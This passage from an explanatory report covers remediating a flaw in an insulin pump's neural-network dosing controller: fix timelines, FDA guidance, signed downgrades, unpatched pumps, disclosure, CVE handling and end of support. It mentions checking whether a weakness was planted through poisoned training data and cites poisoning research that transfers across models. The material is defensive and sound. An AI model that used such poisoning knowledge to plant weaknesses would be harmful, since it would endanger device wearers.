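| Prepare data, or write the code | Days 6–19 | Days 6–10 |
| Train and choose a network | Days 20–24 | Not needed |
| Test | Days 25–39 | Days 11–25 |
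| Release in stages | Days 40–69 | Days 26–32 |
| Offer to every wearer | Day 70 | Day 33 |
| Reach 90% of pumps | Day 90 | Day 53 |

The retrained network is ten days late even if nothing goes wrong. If it fails a test and the maker has to repeat training and testing, wearers get it on day 90. Data preparation takes two weeks because staff need to create safe examples and check whether someone planted the weakness in the original training data.

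The staged release causes most of the delay. It takes 30 days because the maker wants 30,000 patient-days of use before it sends new weights to everyone. Cutting this stage to ten days would meet the time limit but remove most of the evidence that the network is safe. The maker can release the limiter faster because its code is short, engineers can prove what it does, and it can only reduce a dose. The maker still has to check that giving less insulin doesn't leave wearers with dangerously high blood sugar.

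The maker should start work on the new limiter and the retrained network at the same time. It tells wearers about the flaw by day 14 and offers the limiter on day 33, which makes the risk controlled. The retrained network follows on day 70 or later. FDA's guidance allows this, since a protection like the limiter can be the long-term solution if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

The fix must be available by day 60, but it doesn't have to be installed on every pump by then. FDA expects manufacturers to follow up with users after that as needed.

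### How long real fixes have taken

No public dataset appears to show how long medical device makers take to fix security flaws. In its 2026 guidance, FDA asks them to track the share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from identifying a flaw to patching it, and the time from releasing a patch to installing it on all devices in use. Companies give these figures to the agency in submissions and some annual reports. The guidance contains no results or targets.

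The cases described earlier suggest that 60 days is ambitious for pumps and implants. Abbott's pacemaker update came a year after Muddy Waters published its allegations, and the defibrillator update took about eight months more. Animas warned patients five months after CERT/CC notified it and did not plan a firmware fix. Most of these flaws became public before or soon after the 2016 guidance, and all of them made the news, so these cases may not represent current practice. They also involved conventional software, so no company had to retrain a model.

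Companies may now have less time for each report. Participants at a July conference said their work on vulnerabilities had increased sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

### Going back to an older model

All three releases have the zigzag flaw, so going back to older weights would not help. If only 2027.3 had it, restoring 2027.2 would be the obvious remedy, because the maker has already tested that network and thousands of people have worn devices running it.

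FDA advises against downgrades unless they are absolutely necessary for safety, because they can bring back known flaws. The example pump's release 2027.1 may have been trained on mislabelled sensor faults, as described earlier, and its file still has a valid signature. If pumps accepted any older file the maker had signed, an attacker could install release 2027.1.

FDA's suggestion of signing new metadata for a downgrade solves this if the permission is narrow enough. It could work like this:

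1. The maker writes a short message that names the release to remove, the release to restore and the hash of the older file. The message also contains an expiry date and a number that the maker never uses again.
2. Two employees approve the message, and the maker signs it with its secret key.
3. The pump checks the signature and the date, confirms that it is running the named release, and makes sure that it has not seen the number before.
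4. It compares the older file with the hash, installs it, records the change in its log and tells the wearer.

Naming 2027.2 and its hash prevents anyone from using the message to install 2027.1. The expiry date and the single-use number stop an attacker from resending a saved copy after the maker has released a better network.

The maker should also give the pump's weights and firmware separate version numbers. The pump could then return to the June weights while keeping later fixes to the Bluetooth software and the limiter. The maker has to test that combination first, because the older weights may never have run on the newer firmware.

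A simpler method is to release the 2027.2 weights again under a new number, such as 2027.3.1. The pump installs them as an ordinary update, without special permission. The maker must record in the SBOM that the two releases contain the same file, or an investigator may later mistake them for different networks.

Neither method helps if the older network is no longer suitable. If the sensor supplier has changed its product since June, for example, the older network may give worse doses than the flawed one would on an ordinary day. The maker should run the older network on recent readings, without letting it control doses, before restoring it.

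### Pumps left on old versions

On day 53, about 4,000 pumps still lack the new limiter. Some wearers have switched off updates, some have phones that cannot run the latest app, and a few have a spare pump in a drawer. FDA advises assessing flaws on every version in use, which includes versions the company no longer sells.

Three releases of the weights and two of the firmware already make six combinations, and each may respond differently to the same readings. The maker can limit the number of combinations by refusing to install new weights on firmware that lacks the new limiter. That gives wearers a reason to update, but those who don't will keep both the old limiter and the old weights.

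Disabling the pumps to make wearers act would be dangerous because it would cut off their insulin. The maker could first send reminders through the app, then telephone the remaining wearers and offer replacements. If a pump has not connected for weeks, the maker may be able to reach the wearer only through the clinic.

On-device adaptation would make this much harder. The maker could test the zigzag on three releases, but not on 40,000 slightly different networks, some of which might have learned to ignore the pattern and others to overreact to it. A patch to the fixed limiter would still work on every pump, which is another reason to keep the limiter separate from anything that adapts.

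### What to publish

Under FDA's 2016 guidance, a manufacturer's first notice to users should at least describe the flaw and its likely effect, state that the manufacturer is working to reduce the risk as fast as it can, explain any interim protections, and promise that the manufacturer will tell users when a fix is available.

For the example pump, the notice should name the affected releases, show wearers how to check which one they have and say that the pump may give too much insulin when sensor readings jump up and down. It should ask wearers to do a finger-prick test if they see such jumps. The maker should leave out the exact readings that trigger the flaw, because they would help attackers but not wearers. It should also withhold the program that found those readings, since it might find others.

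A CVE entry must identify at least one affected product and the type or cause of the weakness, but it doesn't have to include the exact readings. If the company assigned the CVE number itself, it must publish the entry within 72 hours of making the number public. If the researcher publishes first and the responsible assigner doesn't respond within 72 hours, the CVE program can have another organisation assign the number, so a manufacturer that doesn't respond may lose control of the description.

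The fix can also reveal the flaw, because attackers routinely compare old and new versions of a program to see what the company repaired. A filter written to reject the exact zigzag would reveal that pattern to anyone who extracted the firmware, while some pumps were still unprotected. From the tighter limiter, an attacker would learn only that the maker wanted smaller doses. If the maker retrained the network instead, an attacker could feed the same readings to both versions and look for the largest differences in dose.

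The researcher will want to publish her work, and other manufacturers could learn from it. A reasonable agreement would let her publish a summary when the limiter becomes available and the full method once nearly all pumps have it. A few pumps may never update, so the company should not use slow uptake to delay her indefinitely.

### Flaws shared by related models

A flaw in one network may also exist in others. The three releases all started from glucose-base 1.0, which any company can download, and were trained on data from broadly similar people. Models built differently can share weaknesses too. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) found that poisoned training examples made for one learning algorithm can also work against another, just as inputs crafted to fool one finished model can fool another. Its experiments used spam, malware and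 handwritten digits, so they are only a reason to test for the same problem in pumps.

FDA recommends checking whether a newly found flaw affects a company's other products, including those still in development. For conventional software, the maker can do much of this check with the SBOM, because two products with the same version of a library have the same library code. Two networks trained from the same parent have different weights, and nobody can tell from the files whether they share a weakness, so the maker has to test each one with the zigzag and variations of it.

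The CVE rules fit this situation badly because products should share a number only if they are known to share the vulnerable code. If three companies' pumps had inherited the same weakness from glucose-base 1.0, they would probably get three numbers, with nothing to show the common origin. A CERT/CC note would be a better place to explain the connection, since it can cover several CVE numbers. The maker should warn its ISAO and the model's developer in confidence before the researcher publishes.

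### End of support

Section 524B does not specify how many years a manufacturer must supply patches. FDA accepts that support will end, and recommends that manufacturers tell users in advance when it will end and how responsibility for the remaining risk will pass to them. A hospital can isolate an old device from its network, but a person wearing an insulin pump has fewer options, so the plan for the example pump should include a replacement.

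The date depends partly on suppliers. Support for the example pump's Bluetooth library ends on 30 June 2029, so the maker needs a replacement by then. FDA asks manufacturers to preserve the tools and tests they used to build the original product. For a learned controller, this also means keeping the training data, parent model, training code and simulator. A company that deletes them can still repair the limiter, but it can no longer produce a retrained network that is comparable to earlier releases.

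A learned controller can also become less safe after support ends, even without a new security flaw. The last network released stays fixed while sensors and treatments change, and nobody checks the logs for drift. Before closing its server, the maker could send a final release with the tighter limiter and an end date for automatic dosing, after which the pump would use only its preset rate. The maker would have to warn wearers well in advance, and should not set that date before they can get another pump.

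Researchers may still find flaws in a product after support ends. Under the CVE rules, the end of support is not itself a vulnerability, but assigners should still assign CVE IDs to new flaws in unsupported products. An entry that covers only unsupported products carries the tag "unsupported-when-assigned", which means users should not expect a fix.
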